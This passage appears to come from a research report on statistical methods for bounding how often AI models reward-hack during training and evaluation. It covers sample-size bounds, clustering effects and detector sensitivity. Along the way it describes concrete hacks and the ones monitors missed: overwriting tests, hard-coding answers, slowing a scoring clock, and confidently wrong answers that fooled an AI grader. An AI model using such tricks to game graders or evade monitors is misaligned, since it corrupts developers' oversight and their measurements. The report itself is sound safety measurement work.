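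The second case is closer to reward hacking within an episode, because an agent that has found the grader's files still has their location in its context after a failed attempt to edit them.

The large gain from multiplying also requires that the tests cap the agent's chance of success at each step, whatever happened before it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the link between prepared tests and real use the transport assumption, and test results alone cannot verify it. They show that it can fail when the steps share a cause. If some feature of the situation makes both steps of a two-step hack succeed in 1 percent of episodes, and neither succeeds otherwise, each step has a 1 percent success rate in separate tests. Multiplying gives 0.01 percent for the pair, but the true rate is 1 percent. Reward hacking is likely to have shared causes, because whatever leads a model to look for the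 grader may also lead it to tamper with what it finds.

The ten failures at each of four steps come from a 2024 evaluation of two Gemini models by Mary Phuong and colleagues, who published a Bayesian bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of success in a single complete trial. Later work by Axel Højmark and colleagues found that estimates built from such steps can understate how often agents complete the whole task. These estimates also cover only the route that the steps describe, so tests that find no editing of the grader's files give no bound on how often a model hard-codes the answers.

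### Extrapolating from the most hackable tasks

Some tasks elicit hacking far more often than others, and a large deployment will include worse ones than a small test did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts how much worse they will be. It estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the share of responses to that prompt that show the unwanted behaviour, and studies how the highest values grow with the number of prompts. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) suggests that, in the tail of many distributions, −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

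For example, suppose one task in 100 has a hack probability above 0.1 percent, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 percent. The values of −ln Q are 6.91 and 4.61, a ratio of two-thirds. Multiplying by two-thirds again gives 3.07 for one task in 10,000, or a hack probability of 4.6 percent. Repeating the step gives a forecast of 13 percent for one task in 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set, so a few unusual prompts can shift the forecast a lot.

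The main experiment used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 50, compared with 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

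Most of those experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which can be computed directly from the model's output probabilities, however small it is. A hack can take many forms, so a tester has to run each task repeatedly and count the hacks. Jones and colleagues tried this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 100 to 500 responses per prompt. Their forecasts of the highest probability were typically within a factor of 1.5, but the behaviour had to be common enough on some prompts to appear in those samples. If no task produces any hacks, there is no trend to extrapolate.

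The method also assumes that the worst tasks in the deployment belong to the same smooth tail as the worst tasks in the test. Broken graders can violate this assumption. If one task in 10,000 has a grader that accepts any answer, a test set of 1,000 tasks will contain no such task about 90 percent of the time, and the ten worst ordinary tasks will provide no evidence that such tasks exist.

### Kinds of hack not yet seen

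Reviewers who have found some hacks may want to know how likely the next episode is to show a kind they have not met. I. J. Good published an estimate for this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's:

probability that the next episode shows a new kind ≈ f1 / n

where n is the number of episodes reviewed and f1 is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once. The reasoning is to set aside each episode in turn and ask whether its kind appears anywhere in the rest. It does not for exactly f1 of the n episodes, so a fraction f1/n would have been a surprise.

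Reviewers might read 10,000 random transcripts and find 40 hacks of seven kinds, which occur 25, 8, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. Three kinds appeared once, so the chance that the next episode shows a new kind is about 3 in 10,000. A common formula for the standard error of this estimate is √(f1 + 2 × f2)/n, where f1 and f2 are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice, and n is the number of transcripts. Here it gives 2.6 in 10,000, almost as large as the estimate.

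The estimate also depends on how finely the reviewers sort the hacks. It would be 40 in 10,000, the same as the overall hack rate, if they treated each of the 40 as its own kind, and zero if they treated all 40 as one kind. It is also zero when reviewers find no hacks, because no kind has appeared even once, so it adds nothing to a report of no reward hacking. For a firmer figure, reviewers can fix their list of kinds and then read a fresh sample. If the sample shows nothing outside the list, they can apply the rule of three.

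### Long agent transcripts

An agent may take dozens of turns to carry out a hack, and each turn may look harmless on its own. The methods of Wu and Hilton and of Parulekar and Liu do not apply directly to such hacks, because they define the event as a single token. The method of Angell and colleagues could apply, since it requires only a judge's verdict on the finished output. They give a formula for conversations that multiplies the weights of the turns to get the transcript's weight, but they have not tested it. The environment's replies do not affect this weight, because they have the same probability whichever model is acting.

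Small differences in weight compound over turns. If each turn's weight averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the variation is independent between turns and unrelated to hacking, 1,000 episodes of 50 turns give only about as much information as 13 unweighted ones. At 100 turns, they give less than one unweighted episode would. Angell and colleagues use a partial remedy for single answers: they steer only the opening tokens, then let the original model continue. Applied to episodes, this gives every turn after the switch a weight of exactly 1. It works if the path to a hack begins early, as in the example of opening the grader's files, but much less well if the decisive step comes at turn 40.

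Splitting suits long transcripts better if the tester can save and restore the whole environment, including files and running programs. It also needs a measure of progress towards a hack, which is easier to define for tampering with a grader than for a solution that gradually drifts towards satisfying only the tests. The reasoning behind extreme value forecasts still applies, but they take a lot of compute, since 100 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks means 100,000 full episodes.

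None of these methods gives a rate for a whole training run, because each assumes a fixed model and training keeps changing the model. A developer could apply them to copies of the model saved at different stages of training, but would have to repeat the work for each copy.

For a finished run, reviewers can use the weighting idea without a modified model. They can run a filter that takes little compute, read every transcript it marks as suspicious and a random tenth of the others, and count each hack found among the others ten times. This gives a more precise estimate if most hacks are in the suspicious group, but it does little to lower the upper bound when reviewers find no hacks. If they read 10,000 suspicious transcripts and 299 of the others, and all are clean, the upper bound for the unread transcripts is still 1 percent, unless they know how many hacks the filter misses.

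## Why episodes from one run are not independent observations

Tasks in one environment share a grader, so a loophole in one is often a loophole in all of them. Reviewers therefore learn less from a second episode in the same environment than from an episode in a new one. Similarly, they learn little about what a second run of the same recipe would do, even from millions of episodes in the first run.

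If reviewers draw a simple random sample from the episodes of a finished run, the earlier bounds hold for that run no matter how similar its episodes are. Similarity matters when reviewers pick whole environments to read, or when the claim extends to new environments or new runs. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, makes the same distinction for text classifiers, where the analyst must ask whether the available texts are the whole population or a sample from it.

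### The design effect

The intra-cluster correlation, r, is the share of all the variation in hacking that lies between environments:

r = variance between environments / (variance between + variance within)

If r is 0, every environment has the same hack rate. If r is 1, the model hacks either always or never in any given environment. For environments with m episodes each, the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 formula gives the resulting loss of precision, known as the design effect:

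design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

effective sample size = number of episodes / design effect

Suppose reviewers pick 100 environments at random from a large collection and read 300 episodes in each, 30,000 in total. If r is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.1, or 30.9. The 30,000 episodes then carry about as much information about the hack rate as 970 independent ones.

Reading more episodes from the same environments hardly helps. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of human ratings, implies that one cluster never counts as more than about 1/r independent observations. With r at 0.1, each environment counts as at most ten. Reading 30 episodes in each of the 100 environments gives an effective sample of 769, and reading 300 in each raises it only to 971. Spreading those 30,000 episodes over 1,000 environments would raise it to about 7,700.

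The effect varies widely in size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies when language models name individual people, collected 20 responses to each prompt and measured a correlation of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt. Its 2,400 responses were therefore about as informative as 407 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On another reading test the ratio was only 1.10. The correlation could easily be high for reward hacking, since METR found that o3 reward hacked in under 1 percent of attempts on one suite but in every attempt at one task from another.

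A developer can estimate r from earlier runs in which the model did hack, but should do so separately for each kind of episode. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same formula to AI judges that classify one item several times. Pooling correct and incorrect responses made some judges' repeated verdicts look far more correlated than they were, because the difference between the two groups inflated the pooled correlation.

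Reports must also state what they count. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2 percent, drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The rate per response would better reflect what users receive, but readers cannot calculate it because the card does not give the number of harmful responses.

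### What 100 clean environments rule out

Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula for a clean result is only a rule of thumb, because the design effect describes the variance of an estimate and not the chance of finding nothing. The beta-binomial model calculates that chance directly. It assumes that each environment has its own hack rate, drawn from a beta distribution with average p and correlation r. The probability that all m episodes in one environment are clean is then

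(b/(a + b)) × ((b + 1)/(a + b + 1)) × … × ((b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1))

where a = p(1 − r)/r and b = (1 − p)(1 − r)/r. Raising this to the power of 100 gives the probability that 100 environments are all clean, and the upper bound is the p that makes it 5 percent. For 300 episodes in each environment, the two methods give these bounds:

| Correlation r | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound |
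|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 7,519 | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 971 | 0.31% | 0.09% |
| 0.5 | 199 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

At a correlation of r = 0.1, the bounds differ by a factor of three. Both allow for about 3 percent of environments to produce a hack within 300 episodes. In the beta-binomial model, those environments have an average hack rate of about 3 percent, which makes the overall rate 0.09 percent. If they all had a rate of 10 percent and the rest had none, r would still be about 0.1, but the overall rate would be 0.3 percent. A clean sample isn't enough to tell which pattern is right or to estimate r, so the larger bound is safer to publish.

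The 3 percent figure comes from treating each environment as one observation, since 1 − 0.05^(1/100) is 2.95 percent. A developer with thousands of environments could therefore have dozens with a working exploit. The upper limit is higher for exploits that the model rarely uses. An environment with a hack rate of 0.1 percent has a 74 percent chance of producing 300 clean episodes, so up to 11 percent of environments could have that rate. Showing that fewer than 1 percent of environments are hackable takes 299 clean environments, even if the model hacks every time it can.

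When reviewers do find hacks, they can use a cluster-robust standard error, which requires no assumed value of r. Miller's version starts with the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of episodes in the same environment:

SE = √( SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (x_i − x̄)(x_j − x̄) )

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, x is 1 for a hack and 0 otherwise, x̄ is the observed hack rate, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different episodes that share an environment. Suppose the 30,000 episodes contain 300 hacks, a rate of 1 percent. The standard error is about 0.06 percentage points if the hacks are scattered at random, but 0.7 points if two environments account for 150 hacks each. When no hacks are observed, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so it is useless for a clean result.

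Such methods also need a reasonable number of environments. Anglin simulated 20 authors with about 30 texts each and a correlation of about 0.1. The 95 percent intervals based on the effective sample size contained the true value 93.0 percent of the time, and a correction for the small number of authors raised this to 94.7 percent. With only ten environments, the same correction would cut the effective sample size by another quarter.

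### Choosing which transcripts to read

Reviewers can get more from the same amount of reading by dividing the run into groups, known as strata, and sampling each one separately. The strata could be environments, stages of training or levels of reward. This guarantees that a small environment gets some attention, and it lets reviewers read more where they expect hacks. They must then weight each hack by the number of episodes it represents:

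weight = episodes in the stratum / episodes read from it

Suppose a run has a million episodes, and 50,000 of them earned a high reward on tasks that the starting model could almost never solve. These episodes are suspicious because the model has either learned a great deal or found an exploit. Reviewers read 2,000 of the suspicious episodes and 2,000 of the other 950,000.

| Stratum | Episodes in the run | Episodes read | Hacks found | Weight of each hack |
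|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reward on very hard tasks | 50,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 25 |
| All others | 950,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 475 |

The estimate is 40 × 25, or 1,000 hacks in the run, a rate of 0.1 percent. Without the weights, the estimated rate would be 40 in 4,000, or 1 percent. A simple random sample of 4,000 transcripts would contain only about four hacks, and the standard error of its estimate would be about three times as large.

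Oversampling suspicious episodes weakens the upper bound on the hacking rate when reviewers find no hacks. If all 4,000 transcripts were clean, the bound for the run would be 0.14 percent, compared with 0.075 percent for a clean simple random sample of the same size. Reviewers who want both a tight bound and a better chance of finding hacks can divide their effort between a random sample of the whole run and suspicious episodes.

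Reward is especially useful for stratifying episodes because a successful hack must earn a high score. In the environment where Deng and colleagues let models overwrite the tests, every successful hack earned the full 3.5. If a fifth of episodes earned 3.5, reviewers could rule out a 1 percent rate of successful hacks by showing that the rate among those episodes was below 5 percent. That takes 59 clean transcripts instead of 299, but it doesn't cover unsuccessful attempts.

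Reviewers could also oversample tasks that the starting model already hacks occasionally, though the most common faults before training are not always the ones that spread. Deng and colleagues measured how often the model hacked each problem before training, using 1,024 attempts per problem in one environment and 256 in the other. In the second environment, the grader checked only the examples in the prompt. Ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass were fairly common there at first, and openly hard-coded answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded answers came to dominate training. Deng and colleagues therefore ranked problems by how strongly a rewarded hack on one increased hacking on the others. The three highest-ranked problems all drew hard-coded or shortcut solutions.

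Within a stratum, reviewers should read one attempt at each of many tasks before reading several attempts at the same task. At the correlation in *Who Gets Named*, 16 attempts at one problem give about as much information as 3.3 independent ones. Miller reaches a similar conclusion for ordinary tests. If the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, sampling four answers to each instead of one halves the variance of the score, and sampling more can't reduce it by more than two-thirds in total.

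### One run is one observation

The recipe claim is that repeating a recipe does not produce hacking, and the cluster for this claim is the whole run. The 325 runs that Deng and colleagues collected for *SimHack* show how much runs can differ. They cover 33 recipes, two loopholes and two small models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The recipes vary the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts at each problem. Collecting the runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours. The *onset* of hacking in a run is the first step at which hacks make up at least half of the attempts.

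Deng and colleagues found that the hack rate before training does not determine when onset occurs. A model that hacked more at the start could take much longer to reach onset than one that hacked very little. Onset could also come earlier with more attempts per problem, and it came earlier with easy problems first than with many other problem orders.

The starting rate can matter when everything else is equal and still be a poor guide when other things change. In an earlier experiment, described in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect trained a model with 1 billion parameters to write stories about an ancient forest, while secretly rewarding it for using a particular word. A word that appeared in 7.8 percent of stories before training reached half of them in 11 steps. A word that started at 1.6 percent took 18 steps, and one that started at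 0.3 percent took 45. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the finding of Deng and colleagues, because Prime Intellect changed only the rewarded word, whereas Deng and colleagues compared different starting models and recipes.

Repeated runs of one recipe also differ. Across the eight recipes that Deng and colleagues repeated, the gap between the median onsets of two sets of five runs averaged 24 percent, but it varied widely by recipe, from 9 to 45 percent in seven of them. In the eighth, which had less than half the usual learning rate, the medians always matched, probably because most of its runs never reached onset. Deng and colleagues assign such runs the final training step as their onset.

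Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model in a coding environment where it could overwrite the tests. They ran each setting with ten random seeds and counted a run as hacking once hacks outnumbered correct answers. Without any countermeasure, all ten runs on a hard set of problems hacked, but only six of ten did on an easier set. If the true share of runs that hack on the easier set is 60 percent, a developer who trained once would have a 40 percent chance of a clean run, and one who trained three times would have a 6 percent chance that all three runs were clean.

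With only ten runs on each problem set, the difference between ten of ten and six of ten has a two-sided p of 0.09 under Fisher's exact test, so the counts alone do not establish that easier problems help. The timing is stronger evidence, since hacking began about 70 steps later on the easier set, a statistically significant delay. Prime Intellect's results also suggest that a learnable task competes with the hack. In experiments with a stricter writing task, the secretly rewarded word took 77 steps to reach half of the responses when the model could steadily improve at the task, compared with 38 steps when the task was too hard and 47 when it was trivial. A clean run on problems of moderate difficulty may therefore be weak evidence that the same loophole would go unexploited in a harder set.

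The formula for clean episodes also applies to clean runs. The table shows the highest chance of hacking per run that is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a series of clean repeat runs.

| Clean runs | Chance of hacking per run could still be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Few developers could run as many repeats as the last two rows require. A run of the larger model in *SimHack* took about 49 GPU-hours on average, so 299 repeats would take roughly 14,700 GPU-hours, more than the whole collection of 325 runs took. For a frontier model, even a second run may be too expensive. The bound also applies only to repeats with the same environments, graders and starting model.

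Simulation may replace some of the missing repeat runs. *SimHack* is also the name of a simulator that tracks, for each problem, the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, and learns from real runs how each rewarded attempt changes them. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and then simulated the eight recipes on the larger one. Its predictions of median onset were off by 11 percent on average, less than half the error of estimates from five real runs of the same recipe. But the simulator needs earlier runs with labelled hacks in the same environment, so it cannot predict an exploit that nobody has identified.

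### Runs that end before hacking starts

A clean run shows only that hacking had not taken over by the time training stopped. Statisticians call such an observation *censored* because any onset would come after the last step. One of Prime Intellect's runs had no onset by the definition in *SimHack*, even though the word "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16 percent of forest stories before training and in 47.7 percent at step 100, when the run ended with the rate still rising.

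When a run never reaches onset, Deng and colleagues record its final step as the onset. This gives a correct median if more than half of the runs reach onset, but it makes the average too low. Suppose three of five 200-step runs reach onset at steps 80, 90 and 120 and the other two stay clean. The median is 120 regardless of what the clean runs would have done later. The recorded average is 138, but the true average could be far higher.

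A simple count of clean runs is also misleading if runs have different lengths. Suppose four runs stop at step 200 without hacking, while six continue to step 400 and three of those start hacking, at steps 250, 300 and 350. A simple count gives a hacking rate of three in ten, or 30 percent. The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, counts only the runs still going at each onset. It gives an estimated chance of staying clean to step 400 of 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4, or 50 percent, so the estimated chance of hacking by then is also 50 percent. The method assumes that runs end for reasons unrelated to hacking, which is false if a developer stops a run because it has begun to look suspicious.

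The most direct check is to train for longer. Wong and colleagues extended all their runs on the easier problems from 400 to 800 steps, and the final hack rates barely changed. The clean runs were therefore not clean just because they stopped at 400 steps, though hacking could still emerge after 800.

This check matters most for a recipe designed to delay hacking. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four problem orders that delayed the onset of hacking. In real training, hacking began 97 percent later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. A developer could use such an order to finish training before hacking takes over, but the loophole would remain, and a clean result would not show that a longer run would also be clean.

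### Rare hacks that training can find

Developers often test a model before training it. A clean result at that stage is weak evidence about the run, because training samples far more episodes than any test does and reinforces whatever scores well. If the model hacks with probability p per episode, the chance that N independent episodes include at least one hack is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a hack has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each episode, a run of 10 million episodes contains ten instances on average and has a 99.995 percent chance of containing at least one. A test of 3,000 cases before the run would miss the hack 99.7 percent of the time. The table also includes a run of 59,000 episodes, the average run size in *SimHack*.

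| Probability of the hack per episode | 3,000-case test finds no hack | 59,000-episode run samples it | 10-million-episode run samples it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.7% | 6% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.97% | 0.6% | 63% |

Small experiments are therefore a poor guide to which rare hacks will appear in a large run. A hack with a probability of one in a million would never be sampled in about 94 percent of runs the size of those in *SimHack*, so even ten clean repeats at that size would probably never have sampled it.

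A hack that has been sampled once will take over only if the reward makes it common enough to appear again before other updates push it back down, and the calculation leaves that step out. Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor" below which a hack is safe, but its evidence goes no lower than 0.16 percent, which is 1,600 times as common as one in a million. That figure is also uncertain. All the starting rates in the experiment are whole multiples of one in 640, so the 0.16 percent for "Tuesday" probably rests on a single story. One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.004 to 0.9 percent.

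The calculation also assumes that p stays the same throughout the run and that the test cases resemble the training tasks. As the model gains skill, it may become more likely to find an exploit that it had almost no chance of finding at the start. An average hack rate of one in a million could also mean that the model hacks 1 percent of the time in one environment out of 10,000 and never in the others. A run that includes that environment would soon sample the hack, but a 3,000-case test drawn from the other environments would never find it, even if the developer repeated the test many times.

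## Hacks that the detector misses

Most of the calculations so far assume that the detector flags every hack it checks. Reviewers can allow for misses if they know the detector's sensitivity, but they can only measure sensitivity on hacks they already know about.

### Adjusting the upper bound

With a hack rate of p and a sensitivity of s, the probability that a random transcript contains a hack and the detector flags it is p × s. If the detector raises no false alarms, n transcripts produce no flags with probability (1 − ps)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives

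upper bound = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s ≈ 3 / (ns)

After 3,000 transcripts without a flag, the upper bound on the hacking rate is 0.1 percent for a perfect detector, 0.125 percent for one with 80 percent sensitivity and 0.5 percent for one with 20 percent sensitivity. At 20 percent sensitivity, a tester would need 15,000 transcripts without a flag to lower the bound to 0.1 percent.

Software can check every transcript in a run, which removes sampling error, but the detector can still miss hacks. If it catches each hack independently with probability s (its sensitivity), the chance that it flags none of D hacks is (1 − s)^D. At 80 percent sensitivity, this chance is 20 percent for one hack and 4 percent for two, so a run with no flags contains at most one hack, at 95 percent confidence.

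That result is too optimistic to rely on, because misses are rarely independent. Training reinforces whatever worked, so the hacks in a run tend to repeat the same trick, and a detector that misses the trick once will probably miss it again. Suppose a detector catches every use of 80 percent of tricks and no use of the other 20 percent. If all the hacks in a run use one trick, the detector has a 20 percent chance of missing every hack, even if there are thousands.

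### Correcting for false alarms

A detector that also flags some hack-free transcripts makes the hack rate look higher than it is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If c is the specificity, the flags come from two sources:

share flagged = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

Solving for the hack rate gives

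p = (share flagged + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose a developer runs a detector with 80 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity on 300,000 random transcripts from a much larger run. If none of them contains a hack, the detector will still flag about 300. If the true hack rate is 0.01 percent, the sample contains 30 hacks, the detector catches 24 of them, and the expected number of flags rises to 324. The number of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 17, so a test at the 5 percent level would detect the increase only about 40 percent of the time.

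Even that assumes the developer knows the specificity exactly. If the figure of 99.9 percent came from 10 false alarms in 10,000 transcripts known to be hack-free, the 95 percent interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.05 to 0.18 percent. The developer should then expect between about 140 and 550 false alarms in 300,000 transcripts, so 24 real hacks would not noticeably change the number of flagged transcripts.

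The correction can also produce negative rates. With 280 flags instead of 300, the estimated hack rate in this example is −0.008 percent. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for a film catalogue were negative because the specificity was estimated from only three labelled items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction in a study of scientific peer review, sets negative estimates to zero. A zero produced this way reflects noise in the false-alarm rate, so a developer should not report it as a clean result.

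*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s + c − 1 is small. For example, if a detector with 20 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity flags 12 percent of transcripts, the corrected hack rate is 20 percent. If its specificity is actually 91 percent, the corrected rate is 27 percent.

The correction reweights flags, so it cannot recover the true rate when a detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that checked the work of customer-transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. In one set of conversations, it flagged nothing. The paper calls a near-zero flag rate uninformative, which is right if the detector's sensitivity on the cases at hand is unknown. If the sensitivity s is known, the bound of 3/(ns) still applies.

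The practical remedy for false alarms is to have people read the 324 flagged transcripts, about 0.1 percent of the sample, and separate the 24 hacks from the 300 false alarms. Dividing 24 by the detector's sensitivity of 0.8 gives the correct total of 30. If the reviewers find that every flag is a false alarm, the upper bound on the hack rate is 3/(300,000 × 0.8), or 0.00125 percent. Hacks that the reviewers wrongly dismiss lower the overall sensitivity. If they recognise 90 percent of the hacks they read, it falls from 80 to 72 percent.

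### How many planted hacks to use

If a detector flags all m of the planted hacks in a test, the lowest sensitivity compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is

s = 0.05^(1/m)

The formula for clean cases also applies here, with misses in place of hacks. Catching 10 out of 10 planted hacks supports a sensitivity of at least 74 percent, and catching 59 out of 59 supports at least 95 percent. If the detector misses one, the developer needs 93 planted hacks to support 95 percent.

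The planted hacks must also differ from one another. Fifty-nine copies of one trick with different variable names mostly test whether the detector recognises that trick and provide little evidence about others.

An upper bound on the hack rate should reflect both the limited number of planted hacks and the limited number of transcripts. A simple method splits the 5 percent risk of error between them. The tester calculates a lower limit for sensitivity and an upper limit for the rate of flagged hacks, each at 97.5 percent confidence, and divides the second by the first. For 3,000 transcripts without a flag, this gives:

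| Planted hacks, all caught | Sensitivity supported at 95% | Upper bound on the hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 74% | 0.18% |
| 59 | 95% | 0.13% |
| 299 | 99% | 0.12% |

A perfect detector would give a bound of 0.10 percent. Increasing the number of planted hacks from 10 to 59 tightens the bound considerably, but after that the developer gains more by checking more transcripts than by planting more hacks.

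Other methods carry the two uncertainties through the Rogan-Gladen formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives a confidence interval and a way to divide the labelling effort that shortens it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly simulates new data from the observed rates. Its judge had caught 61 of 70 known positives, so the simulated sensitivity varied from round to round. If the judge had caught 10 out of 10, the same method would have simulated perfect sensitivity every time, and the interval would have included no uncertainty about sensitivity.

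*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this problem with a Bayesian calculation that allows for misses even when none occurred among the labelled cases. It had only 48 labelled cases for each of the two groups it compared, and the interval for the corrected difference between them ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points. The paper adds that more labelled cases would narrow the interval but would not show that the detector performs equally well on unlabelled cases.

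### Anthropic's test of its training monitor

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes running a key component of the system that monitors its reinforcement learning on a set of known, realistic reward hacks. The component detected about 90 percent of the hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue had they appeared in training. It also reliably detected several datasets from earlier research on emergent misalignment.

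The component missed or did not reliably catch these hacks:

- The model tried to use a tool in an unsupported way, and the monitor classed this as inefficiency.
- The model completed only the part of a task that the grader would check, or looked for tasks that offered free points.
- The model stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it.
- The prompt had described the hack as permissible. Anthropic uses such "inoculation" prompts to stop a hack learned in training from spreading to other misbehaviour.

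Most of the missed hacks exploit a flawed reward without tampering with anything, so each step can look like ordinary work. Anthropic also found that the monitor caught deliberately disguised hacks less often.

The figure of 90 percent is a share of the hacks that Anthropic chose to test, so using it as s in the formula for the upper bound would be a mistake. Suppose a test covers ten kinds of hack. The detector flags nine of them in 40 percent of the episodes where they occur, which is often enough for a severe rating, and never flags the tenth, so the test result is 90 percent. But if all ten kinds are equally common in the run, the sensitivity per episode is 36 percent, and if the tenth kind makes up four-fifths of the hacks, it is 8 percent. After 3,000 transcripts without a flag, the upper bound would be 0.11 percent if s is 90 percent, 0.28 percent if s is 36 percent and 1.25 percent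 if s is 8 percent.

The number of hacks tested also matters, and Anthropic's account of the test omits it. Catching 9 out of 10 supports a detection rate of at least 61 percent among similar hacks, while catching 90 out of 100 supports at least 84 percent.

Anthropic's measure is suited to noticing hacks that have become common. If a hack spreads to 10,000 episodes, a monitor that catches 5 percent of them will flag about 500. The same monitor would probably miss a hack that occurred ten times, and a claim that no hacking occurred depends on catching hacks that rare.

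### How accurate detectors are

Measuring a detector's accuracy requires transcripts with independently established labels. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have such transcripts, though none of the labels are perfect. Gabor and colleagues had people check the coding solutions that at least one of their automatic methods flagged. METR (2025) published MALT, a collection of agent transcripts that includes 103 manually reviewed examples of unprompted reward hacking.

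In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents permission to cheat on research tasks and made them describe their methods afterwards. A panel of AI models confirmed each hack by comparing those descriptions with the code and with hidden results. In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted a small model to take shortcuts on coding problems, labelled the results with an AI judge, and had a person audit 305 of the labels. The auditor agreed with 97 percent of them.

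| Detector | Source | Hacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Gabor and colleagues | 2 of 5 | about 1% |
| One AI judge (GPT-5) | Gabor and colleagues | 10 of 12 | 1% |
| Best AI judge | METR | 87% | 5% |
| Three AI judges voting | Huang and colleagues | 472 of 505 | 0 of 102 |
| Rerun on held-out data | Huang and colleagues | 467 of 505 | – |
| Classifier reading the model's internal activations and final code | Jiang and colleagues | 99% | 1% |

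Hidden tests are checks that the model never sees, so a solution that only repeats the visible answers should fail them. Gabor and colleagues flagged any solution that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. On problems with sound tests, this rule missed two hacks because the hard-coded answers failed the visible tests too. It missed a third because the agent had altered the test file but also written a correct solution. Hidden tests are better at finding successful hacks than attempts. All the false alarms were honest solutions that were too slow or overlooked an unusual case.

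The AI judges did better, but small samples make some of the results uncertain. Catching 10 of 12 hacks is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 56 percent. Gabor and colleagues also assumed that most of the solutions nobody flagged were honest, so hacks that every method missed would not count against any method. They note that METR's monitor for an evaluation of GPT-5 had the same miss rate as their own GPT-5 judge, 16.7 percent, but a higher false alarm rate of 4.6 percent. At about that rate, 5 percent, 300,000 hack-free transcripts would produce 15,000 false alarms.

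METR's monitors also missed some obvious hacks. In one case, an agent was supposed to make a program run faster but instead slowed the clock that the scoring script used. The monitor gave the transcript a suspicion score of zero and praised the agent's "valid algorithmic optimizations".

Long transcripts are harder to judge. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models as judges on 5,021 labelled cases from six datasets. The two best were about 93 percent accurate and wrongly flagged 2 to 4 percent of clean cases. For the four strongest judges with complete results, the share of hacks caught was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two datasets of long transcripts with tool use than on the others. The datasets also differ in other ways, so length may not fully explain the gap, but agent training produces transcripts of this kind.

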